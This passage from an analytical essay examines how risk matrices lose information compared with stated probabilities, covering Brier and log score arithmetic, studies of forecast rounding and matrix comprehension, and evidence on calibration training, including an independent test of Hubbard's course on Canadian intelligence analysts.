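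The Brier score is a poor measure of the information lost by grouping tiny probabilities into bands. On the British scale, 0.1% and 0.001% both get a likelihood score of 1. If an expert makes equal numbers of calibrated forecasts at each level, replacing them all with their average of 0.0505% worsens the Brier score by only about 0.05%, from 0.0005045 to 0.0005047. Yet if each event would kill a million people, the expected deaths are 1,000 at 0.1% and 10 at 0.001%. The log score is more sensitive to the difference and worsens by about 8%.

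The same contrast appears across the whole British scale. The middle column below assumes that calibrated forecasts are spread evenly within each band and that the reader replaces each forecast with the band's average. The last column compares two risks in the same band that would do equal harm if they happened.

| Likelihood band | Increase in Brier score | Largest possible ratio of expected harms |
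|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | 0.03% | No limit |
| 0.2–1% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 1–5% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 5–25% | 3% | 5 |
| Above 25% | 25% | 4 |

Replacing a probability with the lowest band barely worsens the Brier score, and the highest band can worsen it most, but the lowest band is by far the worst for someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. An expert's 3% falls between these extremes. Replacing it with a band loses little accuracy, but the reader can no longer tell whether the expected harm is a third of what 3% implies or two-thirds larger.

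These increases in the Brier score are minimums, because they assume the reader knows the average probability of the risks in the band. Using any other figure adds the square of its distance from that average. Someone who reads "above 25%" as its midpoint of 62.5%, when the risks in the band are mostly near 30%, adds about 0.11 to the score. This is a realistic mistake with the British register. The Cabinet Office started its top band as low as 25% because all the risks it assesses are relatively unlikely.

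### When the differences are noise

The formula also shows that a band helps when the differences between the forecasts in it are pure noise. The covariance between forecasts and outcomes is then zero, so the Brier score improves by the variance of the forecasts. David, who gave 10% to a random half of 100 events and 30% to the rest, had a score of 0.17. A band that covered both figures would replace them with 20% and improve his score to 0.16. But if a single band covered all the forecasts of the well-informed Ben, who gave 80% to some events and 5% to the others, his score would worsen from 0.07 to 0.16, the same as that of Anna, who gave every event 20%.

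Sorting forecasts into bands makes them neither better nor worse when, within the bands, the covariance between forecasts and outcomes is half the variance of the forecasts. Events with a forecast 10 points higher then happen 5 points more often. Bands make the forecasts worse if that gap in frequency is larger and better if it is smaller. Stephenson and colleagues describe this sorting as a crude form of smoothing.

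The differences between forecasts that a risk matrix puts in the same band may well be noise. Satopää and colleagues attributed about half of untrained forecasters' Brier score to noise, but their figure covers the whole range of probabilities, not differences within a band. Researchers have tested whether those finer differences matter by rounding real forecasts to see if accuracy falls. Even where bands help, they remove real differences along with random ones. Averaging several independent estimates reduces the noise and still gives the organisation a number.

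### Arithmetic on the scores

Multiplying the scores can give very different risks the same rating. In the Business Services Organisation's matrix, a rare catastrophe ties with an almost certain event that has negligible consequences. The ranking also depends on the formula. Wall reproduces a US Army matrix that scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequence from 1 to 4, then adds 0.4 times the likelihood score to 0.6 times the consequence score. A catastrophe that will "almost never" happen gets 2.8, and a "likely" event with marginal consequences gets 2.4. Multiplying the same scores gives 4 and 6, which reverses the order.

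The direction of the scale can matter just as much. Five of the 30 papers that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined used 1 for the worst level instead of the mildest. On five-point scales for likelihood and severity, a rare catastrophe scores 5 (1 × 5) and a risk in the middle of both scales scores 9 (3 × 3), whichever end is the worst. The middling risk ranks first when 5 is the worst level, but the catastrophe ranks first when 1 is, because a lower score then means a worse risk.

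Averaging scores can also understate a probability. The 2025 British register plots conventional attacks on infrastructure at a single point, which it describes as an average of several scenarios. If officials average the scores, a scenario with a 0.6% chance (score 2) and one with a 15% chance (score 4) average to 3, which means 1–5%. The average of the two probabilities is 7.8%, which belongs in band 4.

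Adding scores is easier to defend if each step on both scales multiplies the underlying quantity by the same amount, because adding the scores then amounts to multiplying probability by harm, apart from the rounding into bands. The car industry's standard hazard analysis, which Krisper describes, adds scores from roughly logarithmic scales in this way. The British likelihood bands mostly rise in fivefold steps, so their scores could be added this way if the severity bands rose in fivefold steps too.

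### Keeping the number beside the matrix

An organisation that records the expert's 3% next to the score avoids these harms to the forecast. The matrix can still harm the decision if people act on the colour and ignore the number, but better design can reduce that harm. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, found a flaw in matrices for weather warnings that ask separately about moderate, severe and extreme events. Suppose a warning requires at least a 10% chance in one of these categories. A forecast of 9% for each leads to no warning, while 11% for moderate and zero for the others leads to a yellow one. Yet the first forecast implies a 27% chance of at least moderate weather, and the second only 11%. They propose asking for the chance of moderate weather or worse, severe or worse, and extreme, then issuing the highest warning triggered by any of the three. An AI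 risk register could similarly ask for the chance of at least a thousand deaths, at least a million, and so on, instead of placing one scenario in one cell.

They also show how to choose the edges of the bands. If failing to warn of an event is four times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is worthwhile once the probability reaches 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. For that decision, a matrix with an edge at 20% is as useful as the exact probability, because the forecaster only needs to know which side of the edge the probability is on. The same rule explains why an ordinary scale suits catastrophes badly. If failing to prevent an AI catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution, and the precaution would work, it is worth taking once the probability exceeds about 0.1%. That threshold lies inside the lowest British band, so the organisation cannot tell from a likelihood score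 of 1 whether to act.

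## Evidence from people who use matrices, and the case for keeping them

Whether sorting forecasts into bands helps or does harm depends on whether the differences it erases are noise or real. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested which is more common in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) by rounding 888,328 real forecasts. 1,832 people made these forecasts from 2011 to 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a research team in the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament. They gave percentages for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

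The researchers divided the probability scale into bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, and calculated how much the Brier score worsened. They used several sets of bands, each based on a way that intelligence analysts express uncertainty. The two-band set represents phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is probably true. The three-band set represents low, moderate and high confidence, and the seven-band set represents a list of terms from "remote" to "almost certain". The official US version of that list has narrow bands at both ends, below 5% and above 95%.

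The table gives the average increase in the Brier score per question, with the median in brackets. Superforecasters are the people the project selected each year as its top 2%.

| Forecasters | 2 bands | 3 bands | 7 equal bands | 7 official bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained individuals | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
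| Trained groups | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Rounding forecasts to two or three bands clearly reduced accuracy. Rounding to seven reduced it very little for most people, and the best forecasters lost the most under every system. The superforecasters' losses look larger than they are because their Brier scores were so close to zero before rounding. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance to an event that does not happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7% raises the score to 0.0049, which is about twelve times as high but only 0.0045 worse.

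Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bands that caused no statistically detectable loss of accuracy. The average superforecaster needed 11.3, while a typical forecaster outside that group needed three or four. Part of this gap may arise because the test detects small losses more easily in people who made many forecasts. Still, a five-level scale may be precise enough for many ordinary forecasters if its levels are in the right places.

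### The lowest band

The results differ at the bottom of the scale, where estimates of catastrophe lie. When the researchers rounded all forecasts below about 14% to 7%, the superforecasters' Brier scores became 86% worse on average. Across all forecasters, the average score worsened by 3.4%, but the median improved by 0.5%. With the log score, the median improved by 7.5%.

Overconfidence can explain the improvement. Many people answered 0%, and some of the events they ruled out happened. Rounding 0% to 7% improves the average Brier score if more than 3.5% of those events happen. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which runs a project to forecast mass killings, that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. In the published results, this holds for superforecasters but not for the typical group score.

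None of this shows whether anyone can tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk. The questions closed an average of 76 days after the forecast, and the lowest of the seven equal bands runs from zero to 14%. Rounding a 0.01% chance of an AI disaster to the middle of that band would raise it to 7%, which is 700 times higher. That might be a good correction for a careless forecaster, but it shouldn't be applied to every small probability.

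All the forecasters in the study gave percentages, and the researchers rounded them into bands afterwards. The results therefore measure what a reader loses when an organisation keeps only the band, but not how well the same people would have forecast if they had thought in bands from the start.

### What the labels mean to different people

Many matrices have words on their axes instead of percentages, which adds another source of error. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. Friedman and colleagues recount that the Chiefs' written report to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were favourable, but the officer who wrote the report had meant "not too good".

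One solution is to define the words, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does in its reports, where terms such as "very likely" stand for published ranges of probability. In a 2009 study, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested how people read the panel's terms. According to *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, interpretations varied hugely even among people who had the definitions. A definition in a separate guide may therefore do little for a manager who sees only the word "unlikely" in a risk register. Printing the range beside the word is an easy improvement, and printing the expert's percentage is better still.

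People also disagree when they fill in a matrix. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), David Ball and John Watt found that different assessors gave the same hazard of a public leisure activity very different ratings. The ratings still varied widely after the assessors had taken time to reflect and learn. Ball and Watt attributed much of this variation to differences in people's beliefs and outlook, which a better-designed matrix would not remove.

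### Whether a matrix helps the reader

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. In the first, 1,426 people received information about hypothetical flood risks in one of four forms. Three were matrices: a standard one with rectangular cells, one with square cells, and one whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner. The fourth was a short paragraph of text. All four used the likelihood bands of the British risk register.

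Participants then answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two flood defences had reduced the likelihood more. They averaged 7.60 correct answers with the standard matrix, 7.20 with square cells, 7.75 with growing cells and 7.21 with text. Only the scores with growing cells were significantly higher than those with text, by about half a question.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, varied the labels as well. Some people saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times as large as the one before. They also varied whether the meaning of the levels appeared in a separate key or as part of the matrix or text. The average scores out of 18 were:

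| Labels | Explanation of levels | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The labels affected scores far more than the grid did. Overall, people who saw the numbers 1 to 625 scored 10.39, against 7.61 for those who saw 1 to 5. The improvement remained when the researchers left out questions such as "how many times more likely is risk A?", which participants could answer almost directly from the larger numbers. People using either of the two matrices scored slightly higher overall than those using text, but no difference between any two formats was statistically reliable on these questions. When the researchers added six easier questions about reading off a risk's likelihood and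 impact, people using either matrix scored reliably higher than those using text.

These results support the objection to ordinal scores. People who see a 2 and a 4 tend to forget that the underlying probabilities may differ 25-fold, even after being told. Changing the labels is an easy fix for likelihood but riskier for severity, because the label 625 is correct only if harms rise in fivefold steps. No single number can describe a top severity band that has no upper limit. Sutherland and colleagues themselves warn that such numbers could make a rough assessment look more precise than it is.

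The experiments tested only a small part of what matrices are for. Each grid showed only one or two risks, while a real register may show dozens, and a matrix should have a bigger advantage over text when there are more risks to compare. Most participants had no experience with matrices. The experiments also did not test the effect of colours, which may influence a busy manager more than the text on the axes does.

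### Matrices in the oil industry

In their study of oil and gas companies, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined the matrices themselves, not how people read them, and found inconsistent colours and scales running in opposite directions. According to JPT, they searched for "risk matrix" and found 527 papers, then removed those from before 2000, kept those that both recommended and demonstrated a matrix, and dropped repeated examples, leaving 30. The sample therefore shows what engineers present to one another as good practice, which may well be better than what companies usually do.

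They also tested what happens when a company moves the edges of its bands, by keeping the lowest band fixed and using a multiplier to set the width of the others. The two matrices below show how this can change the ranking of two risks, one with a likelihood score of 4 and a loss of $900,000, and the other with a likelihood score of 3 and a loss of $5 million. Both matrices have five severity bands, and the lowest ends at $100,000.

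| Each band's upper edge is | Score of the $900,000 risk | Score of the $5 million risk | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the previous one | 4 × 5 = 20 | 3 × 5 = 15 | $900,000 risk |
| 10 times the previous one | 4 × 2 = 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 | $5 million risk |

Neither risk has changed. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found that rankings were unstable in this way for most of the scoring systems they tried, and they knew of no established rule for choosing the bands. They also found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions about risk. *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis on the same 30 papers, adds that the papers promoted matrices without discussing alternatives or weighing the advantages and disadvantages.

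This is good evidence that companies adopted matrices without testing them. It is weaker evidence that the matrices did damage, because nobody followed the companies' decisions to see whether they neglected a large risk or overspent on a small one. In *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010), Hubbard and Dylan Evans argued more broadly that the benefits users see in scoring methods are probably illusory. They drew on research into ordinal scales, verbal labels and errors of judgement, along with some data of their own. Their argument also rests on evidence about the parts of a scoring method rather than a trial of the whole.

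### The "analysis placebo"

A placebo effect could explain why risk matrices are popular even if they are flawed. Hubbard and Seiersen write that any appearance of working is "probably a type of 'analysis placebo'", meaning that the method makes people more confident without making them more accurate. Hubbard had made the comparison before their book, warning in eWEEK's *Getting More Precise at Risk Assessment* (2003) that a risk scale of 1 to 5 was about as effective as a placebo.

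Hubbard and Samuelson, in their 2009 article for INFORMS, base the claim on three experiments. One is the test of the Analytic Hierarchy Process in college admissions. Another, from 2008, found that people given more information became more confident even after their decisions had stopped improving. In *Additional information*, Jason Collins describes an earlier experiment that showed the same effect. Horse-racing experts predicted the winners of ten-horse races from 5, 10 and eventually 40 facts about the horses. They picked 17% of the winners with either 5 or 40 facts, but the share they expected to get right rose from 19% to over 30%.

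*Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995) reports three studies in which people became more confident in their judgements after talking to others. Heath and Gonzalez favour the explanation that people persuade themselves while explaining their choices. Companies often fill in risk matrices at meetings where everyone has to justify a score, so the same effect may make people more confident in their scores.

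Hubbard and Seiersen's book lists more examples, including stock-picking, psychological diagnosis and lie detection. None involved a risk matrix. Hubbard and Seiersen acknowledge that these are other kinds of problem, but argue that anyone who thinks cybersecurity is immune should have to prove it. The examples are a good reason to ignore testimonials from satisfied users, but they do not show that matrices have no real benefit. Showing that would require an experiment that measured both confidence and accuracy with and without a matrix.

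The same suspicion applies to the methods Hubbard and Seiersen recommend. In the lie-detection study, trained people were more confident than untrained people and less accurate. A Monte Carlo simulation with a smooth curve and a dollar figure could reassure a board at least as much as a coloured grid. Hubbard would presumably agree that his own methods have to pass the same test, and he cites measured results for some of them.

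### The defenders' case

Practitioners rarely claim that a matrix measures risk accurately. Julian Talbot, a risk consultant, answered Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* with an article called *What's Right with Risk Matrices?*, and the consultancy Risktec cites both. Risktec's *The Matrix Reloaded* credits the matrix with "considerable benefits in promoting discussion" and with giving people a common understanding of their risks. It also warns that users may believe a matrix is more accurate than it can be, or use it to justify a decision they have already made.

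Risk matrices plausibly help discussion. Filling in a grid makes a group name its risks and consider the likelihood and harm of each. It also exposes disagreement, since two people who choose different cells have to explain why. When Hubbard and Seiersen surveyed cybersecurity specialists, 64% of those who answered the question agreed that ordinal scales help build consensus for action. But one would expect a placebo to build consensus too, and Heath and Gonzalez's results suggest that a meeting may make people more confident without making them better informed.

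Discussion can still improve forecasts. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to teams, and Friedman and colleagues found that team members could make slightly finer distinctions between probabilities than people who worked alone. Those teams discussed percentages. A group can have the same structured conversation about a list of risks with columns for probability and harm, so the benefit does not depend on having a matrix. Hubbard made this point more sharply in a comment on *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, writing that many scoring methods are just as formal and structured as astrology.

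A better argument for matrices is that they are quick to read. The British register has to present many different risks to ministers, emergency planners and the public, most of whom will not read a technical report on each. A grid lets them see roughly how likely and how harmful each risk is. Sutherland and colleagues' experiments found that matrices had at most a small advantage over text, but they did not test a full register. Nobody has shown that a matrix communicates faster or better than a ranked chart of expected harm, or than a plot of the same risks on axes marked with actual probabilities. Such a plot would look almost the same as a matrix and would not need bands.

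The most serious defence of matrices is that numbers can convey false precision. If an expert has very little evidence about AI disasters, 3% may look like a measurement when it is closer to a guess. In a leading textbook, the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal makes a similar argument against numbers, asking how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction. For calibrated forecasts, the difference is real but small. Replacing equal numbers of 60% and 70% forecasts with 65% worsens the Brier score by about 1%, from 0.225 to 0.2275.

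Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this worry in survey experiments with national security professionals. Decision makers who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more willing to gather further information. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the weaker performers. These results support the defenders' worry about people who produce estimates, but not about people who read them. Practice might cure the overconfidence, which the rounding study suggests is worst at the ends of the scale.

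A matrix does little to prevent false precision, because its designers fix the width of each band in advance, regardless of how unsure a particular expert is. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of an AI disaster could reasonably be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, a range that touches four of the five likelihood bands on the British scale. Placing the disaster in band 3 would put its probability between 1% and 5%, which is much more precise than the expert's opinion. Writing "3%, plausibly 0.1% to 20%" is more honest and takes no more space.

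### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared the same experts' forecasts with and without a risk matrix. In 2013, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no evidence that matrices improved decisions, and in 2021 Sutherland and colleagues reported that there were still no experiments on how people perceive, use and understand matrices. NASA's comparison between simulations and ordinal scoring is the closest, but it did not isolate the effect of the scores.

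Hubbard and Seiersen's claim that matrices add error to experts' judgement is therefore partly an inference. It is well established that replacing a percentage with a band loses information, at least when there are few bands or the forecasters are good. Nobody knows whether thinking in cells also makes the expert's underlying judgement worse. It might help some people, as rounding did for overconfident forecasts near zero. The claim that a matrix improves judgement is no better supported, so an organisation that relies on the grid alone is losing information for benefits that nobody has measured.

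The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask a group of experts for forecasts on a few hundred questions that will resolve within a year. Each expert would choose a matrix cell before giving a percentage on a random half of the questions, and give only a percentage on the rest. Comparing the Brier scores would show whether the matrix had changed the forecasts' accuracy. To test decisions, the researchers could give the cells to one set of managers and the percentages to another, ask both to divide the same budget among the risks, and calculate how much harm each allocation would prevent. AI companies could include questions about security breaches or failed safety tests, which happen often enough to score. The results would not show how a matrix affects estimates of a catastrophe that has never happened.

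## The calibration course Hubbard and Seiersen recommend, and an independent test of it

Researchers have tested calibration training far more than risk matrices, and one team has tested the course that Hubbard's firm sells. Hubbard and Seiersen's optimism about such training is common. For example, the Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide to better decisions, compares calibration to physical fitness, which people build through habit, feedback and repetition.

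### How the course works

The course, Calibrated Probability Assessments, has six online video modules and takes three to four hours. Hubbard also teaches calibration in person, and the FAIR Institute's *What Is Calibrated Estimation in Cyber Risk?* advertises a one-day version for security analysts. Kelly and Mandel, who ran the independent test, describe the online course in detail.

Trainees take a short quiz before they learn any techniques. Some questions are statements, such as "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus". Trainees decide whether each is true and say how confident they are, from 50% to 100%. Other questions ask trainees for a range they are 90% sure contains the answer, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth. Trainees see the correct answers and compare their score with the one their confidence implied. Someone whose confidence averages 80% over ten statements should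 get about eight right, so a score of six suggests overconfidence.

Five more quizzes follow, with the same feedback after each. By the end, trainees have judged 100 statements and given 100 ranges. On a 20-statement quiz, they count as not yet calibrated if the number they get right differs by more than two from the number their confidence implied. If fewer than 14 of their 20 ranges contain the answer, they are probably overconfident.

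These rules catch severe overconfidence but little else, because 20 questions are too few. A perfectly calibrated person who gave 75% to all 20 statements would fall outside the two-point margin about 19% of the time by chance. Someone whose "90%" ranges contain the answer only 70% of the time would score 14 or more about 61% of the time.

### The equivalent bet

The course's main technique is the equivalent bet test. *Improve Your Estimations with the Equivalent Bet Test* (Martin-Vegue, 2019) traces it to a "probability wheel" that decision analysts Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein described in 1975. Hubbard revived it under its present name in 2007.

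Suppose a security analyst says there is an 80% chance that her company will suffer a data breach this year. She imagines choosing between two games. In one, she wins $1,000 if the breach happens. In the other, she spins a wheel that pays $1,000 on 80% of spins. She would rather spin the wheel, so she thinks the breach is less than 80% likely. She tries again with a 60% wheel and prefers to bet on the breach, so 60% is too low. With a 70% wheel she doesn't care which game she plays, so 70% is her probability. Her attitude to risk doesn't affect her answer, because both games have the same prize and differ only in the chance of winning it.

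For a 90% range, she treats each end as a separate bet at 95%. If she thinks a breach would cost between $200,000 and $2 million, she compares a bet that the cost will be below $2 million with a wheel that pays 95% of the time. If she prefers the wheel, she raises the upper limit until she has no preference, then tests the lower limit the same way. According to Hubbard's firm, most people prefer the wheel at first and then widen their ranges too little, so it advises trainees to start with an extremely wide range and narrow it.

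The bet helps people report what they believe, but it does not test whether the belief is right. It also assumes that the prize is worth the same whether or not the event happens. An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% might prefer a 3% wheel because $1,000 would be of little use after the catastrophe. Following the rule, she would then lower her estimate even though she does not think the catastrophe is any less likely.

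Trainees also learn the "premortem", a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein. They assume that their estimate is wrong, think of plausible reasons why, and revise it. Someone estimating the population of Toronto might realise how little she knows about the city and widen her range. Finally, trainees adjust their answers to correct for their errors on earlier quizzes. The firm encourages them to keep scoring their real estimates after the course ends.

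Hubbard's own evidence comes from the more than 2,000 people his firm has trained. The firm tells new trainees that calibrated people typically get 17 to 19 of 20 ranges right, and its course includes figures on how earlier groups improved. The firm writes the quizzes behind these data, trains people to pass them and marks the answers. The data may well show that trainees get better at the quizzes, but an organisation buying the course needs to know whether they also improve on other questions.

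### The laboratory experiments behind it

Calibration training is much older than the course. In a 1958 experiment by the psychologists Adams and Adams, 14 people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and after each of five sessions they saw how well calibrated they had been. Their calibration error fell by an average of 48%, while the error of six people who did not get this feedback rose by 36%.

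*A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 2013), a chapter that first circulated as a draft in 1969, describes an attempt to train Harvard students to give better ranges. For each of ten unknown quantities, the students gave a 98% range and a narrower range that should have contained the answer half the time. They then received a detailed report on their results, with a plea to spread their extreme values further apart, and estimated ten new quantities.

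| Students | Answers outside the 98% range, before and after | Answers inside the 50% range, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Business School groups | 39%, then 23% | 33%, then 44% |
| Group from a course for other departments | 21%, then 9% | 36%, then 43% |
| Perfect calibration | 2% | 50% |

Training cut the miss rate by roughly half, but it remained far above 2%. The students had certainly learned to widen their ranges, though it is less clear that they had learned which ones to widen.

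In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) ran a much longer programme. Participants answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions, gave a probability for every answer, and discussed their results with an experimenter after each session. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had similar results. The benefits carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

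*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) reports an experiment in which football forecasts improved just as abruptly. Feedback on calibration helped in a single step, between the second and third sessions, while learning the results alone had very little effect.

Such fast learning suggests that people may be learning something very simple, such as "lower your numbers", because learning to recognise which answers deserve more confidence would presumably take longer.

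Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found signs of this in a follow-up, which they report in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* Three months to a year after the training, 15 of their trainees answered 500 questions about populations, distances and history. The researchers compared the trainees with 12 untrained people and eight experts on probability judgement, including themselves. The untrained group was overconfident by about 6 percentage points, and the trained group was underconfident by about 3. All eight experts were underconfident, by an average of about 7 points. The experts had apparently overcorrected because they knew that people are usually overconfident.

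The trained group was the best calibrated of the three, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warned that this might be luck, because the test was about as hard as the training questions. They also measured how well people adjusted to difficulty, by dividing the rise in average confidence from hard to easy questions by the rise in accuracy. A perfect score is 1. The experts averaged 0.60, the untrained group 0.37 and the trained group 0.30. The trained group's confidence rose only about 3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy, and they were no better than the untrained group at telling easy questions from hard ones.

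### The test on Canadian intelligence analysts

Kelly and Mandel tested Hubbard's commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, who had an average of five years' experience. One of the organisations they worked for already used the course and had asked whether it worked. Neither researcher had any ties to Hubbard's firm, and the Canadian government paid the normal price for the licences.

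About a week before the course, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements, each comparing the populations of two cities, such as New York and Tokyo. They also gave, for each of 20 cities, a range they were 90% sure contained its population. Most took a second test of similar difficulty within a few days of finishing the course. All 70 analysts took the course, so there was no control group.

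Kelly and Mandel measured the size and direction of each analyst's calibration error. The table gives the changes as *d*, the average change divided by how much the change varied between analysts.

| | 90% ranges | True-or-false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | Overconfident | Underconfident |
| Size of the error | Much smaller (*d* = 1.05) | Slightly larger, but not statistically significant (*d* = 0.22) |
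| Direction of the error | Less overconfident (*d* = 1.17) | More underconfident (*d* = 0.37) |

The analysts' ranges improved greatly after the course but were still not well calibrated. Kelly and Mandel's published averages imply that fewer than half of the 90% ranges contained the true population before the course, and between 60% and 80% did afterwards.

After the course, the analysts were still overconfident about ranges and had become more underconfident about statements. These errors nearly cancelled out in the average across both tasks, where overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1, so the average makes the result look almost perfect. Kelly and Mandel acknowledge that they were lucky to have tested both. The course would have looked highly effective if they had tested only ranges, and harmful if they had tested only statements.

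They conclude that the course mainly lowered the analysts' confidence and did not make them better judges of their own knowledge. Better self-knowledge should have reduced overconfidence on the ranges and raised confidence on the statements. Instead, confidence fell on both. The fall on the statements was larger than the change in underconfidence suggests, because accuracy also fell, from 80% to 76%. Underconfidence still grew, so confidence must have dropped by more than 4 points.

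Kelly and Mandel also found that the analysts who improved most on one task were no more likely to improve on the other (*r* = −0.06). They see this as further evidence against a general gain in self-knowledge, but the evidence is weak. With 20 questions per test, luck alone moves a typical analyst's accuracy on the statements by about 9 points, which could easily hide a real link between the two improvements. Moreover, if the course simply made some people more cautious than others, one would expect those whose confidence fell most on one task to show larger falls on the other, but those changes were uncorrelated too.

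The course materials could plausibly explain the shift. They cover overconfidence much more than underconfidence, and include a warning that most people are overconfident, especially at first. The tables that explain the results list two levels of overconfidence, "slightly" and "extremely", but only one of underconfidence. In the premortem, trainees give reasons why an estimate is wrong but never reasons why it might be right. An analyst who was already too cautious would find much in these materials to encourage more caution.

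### What a trainer could reply

A trainer could fairly point out that Kelly and Mandel tested an unusual group. Intelligence analysts may be more underconfident than most experts because of their jobs. If most of Hubbard's customers are overconfident, a course that lowers confidence will help them even if it does nothing else. Kelly and Mandel accept this and advise organisations to find out whether their own experts are overconfident or underconfident before buying a course.

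The improvement on ranges also matters a great deal for the method Hubbard and Seiersen recommend, because if experts give ranges for losses that are far too narrow, a Monte Carlo simulation will make very large losses look much rarer than they are. But the simulation also requires the probability that an event will happen, and that judgement is much closer to the true-or-false task, on which the analysts got worse.

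Some evidence suggests that short, general training can improve real forecasts. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. This answers the objection that quiz skills never transfer to other subjects. The students may not have become better judges of their own knowledge, though, because lowering everyone's confidence would also help a group that starts out overconfident.

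The study had no control group, so the analysts may have changed their answers simply because they took a second test. But it is hard to see why repetition would make the same analysts less overconfident on one task and more underconfident on the other, unless it also lowered their confidence generally. The on-screen slider for the true-or-false statements started at 50%, which may have pulled the answers down, but it started there in both tests and so cannot easily explain the change.

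### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning experts to Hubbard's course, to no training, or to a single instruction to be less confident, and then asking everyone both easy and hard questions. If the course improves self-knowledge, confidence should fall on the hard questions, where people are usually overconfident, and rise on the easy ones, where they are often underconfident. If the course only lowers confidence, confidence should fall on both, and the instruction might work as well as the course. Asking each person 200 questions instead of 20 would reduce the error from luck from about 9 points to 3. Kelly and Mandel suggest varying the difficulty of the training questions too, since people who practise only on hard ones may learn to doubt all their answers. Testing the experts again some months later, with questions from their own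 work, would show whether the effect lasts and is useful.

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, ran a similar experiment with 84 students who knew little about art. The students looked at slides of artworks and gave the probability that each came from the later of two periods. Stone and Opel then randomly divided them into three groups. One received personal feedback on calibration, another heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and the third did an unrelated task. All of them then judged new slides. The first figure in each cell is from before the training and the second is from after.

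| Measure | Calibration feedback | Art lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | 18.8, then 10.6 | 17.6, then 18.4 | 18.8, then 16.8 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | 4.2, then −2.2 | 4.1, then 11.2 | 4.9, then 2.3 |
| Resolution, hard slides | 0.048, then 0.039 | 0.054, then 0.092 | 0.055, then 0.056 |
| Brier score, hard slides | 0.293, then 0.259 | 0.287, then 0.233 | 0.286, then 0.273 |

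Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence on the hard slides, where the students needed it. On the easy slides, the students who received feedback went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, but this shift was not reliably larger than in the group with no training. These results fit Kelly and Mandel's explanation but do not prove it.

### Learning about the subject

Unlike the feedback, the lecture improved resolution, because it taught the students how to tell a medieval sculpture from a Renaissance one. On the hard slides, only the lecture group's Brier score improved reliably more than the untrained group's. These students made better forecasts even though they were still badly overconfident.

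Oskamp's experiment with personality tests also showed that people can become better calibrated without becoming more accurate. The undergraduates who learned his four rules became better calibrated because they classified more patients correctly, while their average confidence stayed at 78%. Oskamp gave the other undergraduates feedback on their calibration instead. They became better calibrated by lowering their confidence from 78% to 74%, while their accuracy stayed at 68%.

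Sarah Lichtenstein helped design the most intensive training experiment, but later, in 1982, she and Kadane wrote that attempts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

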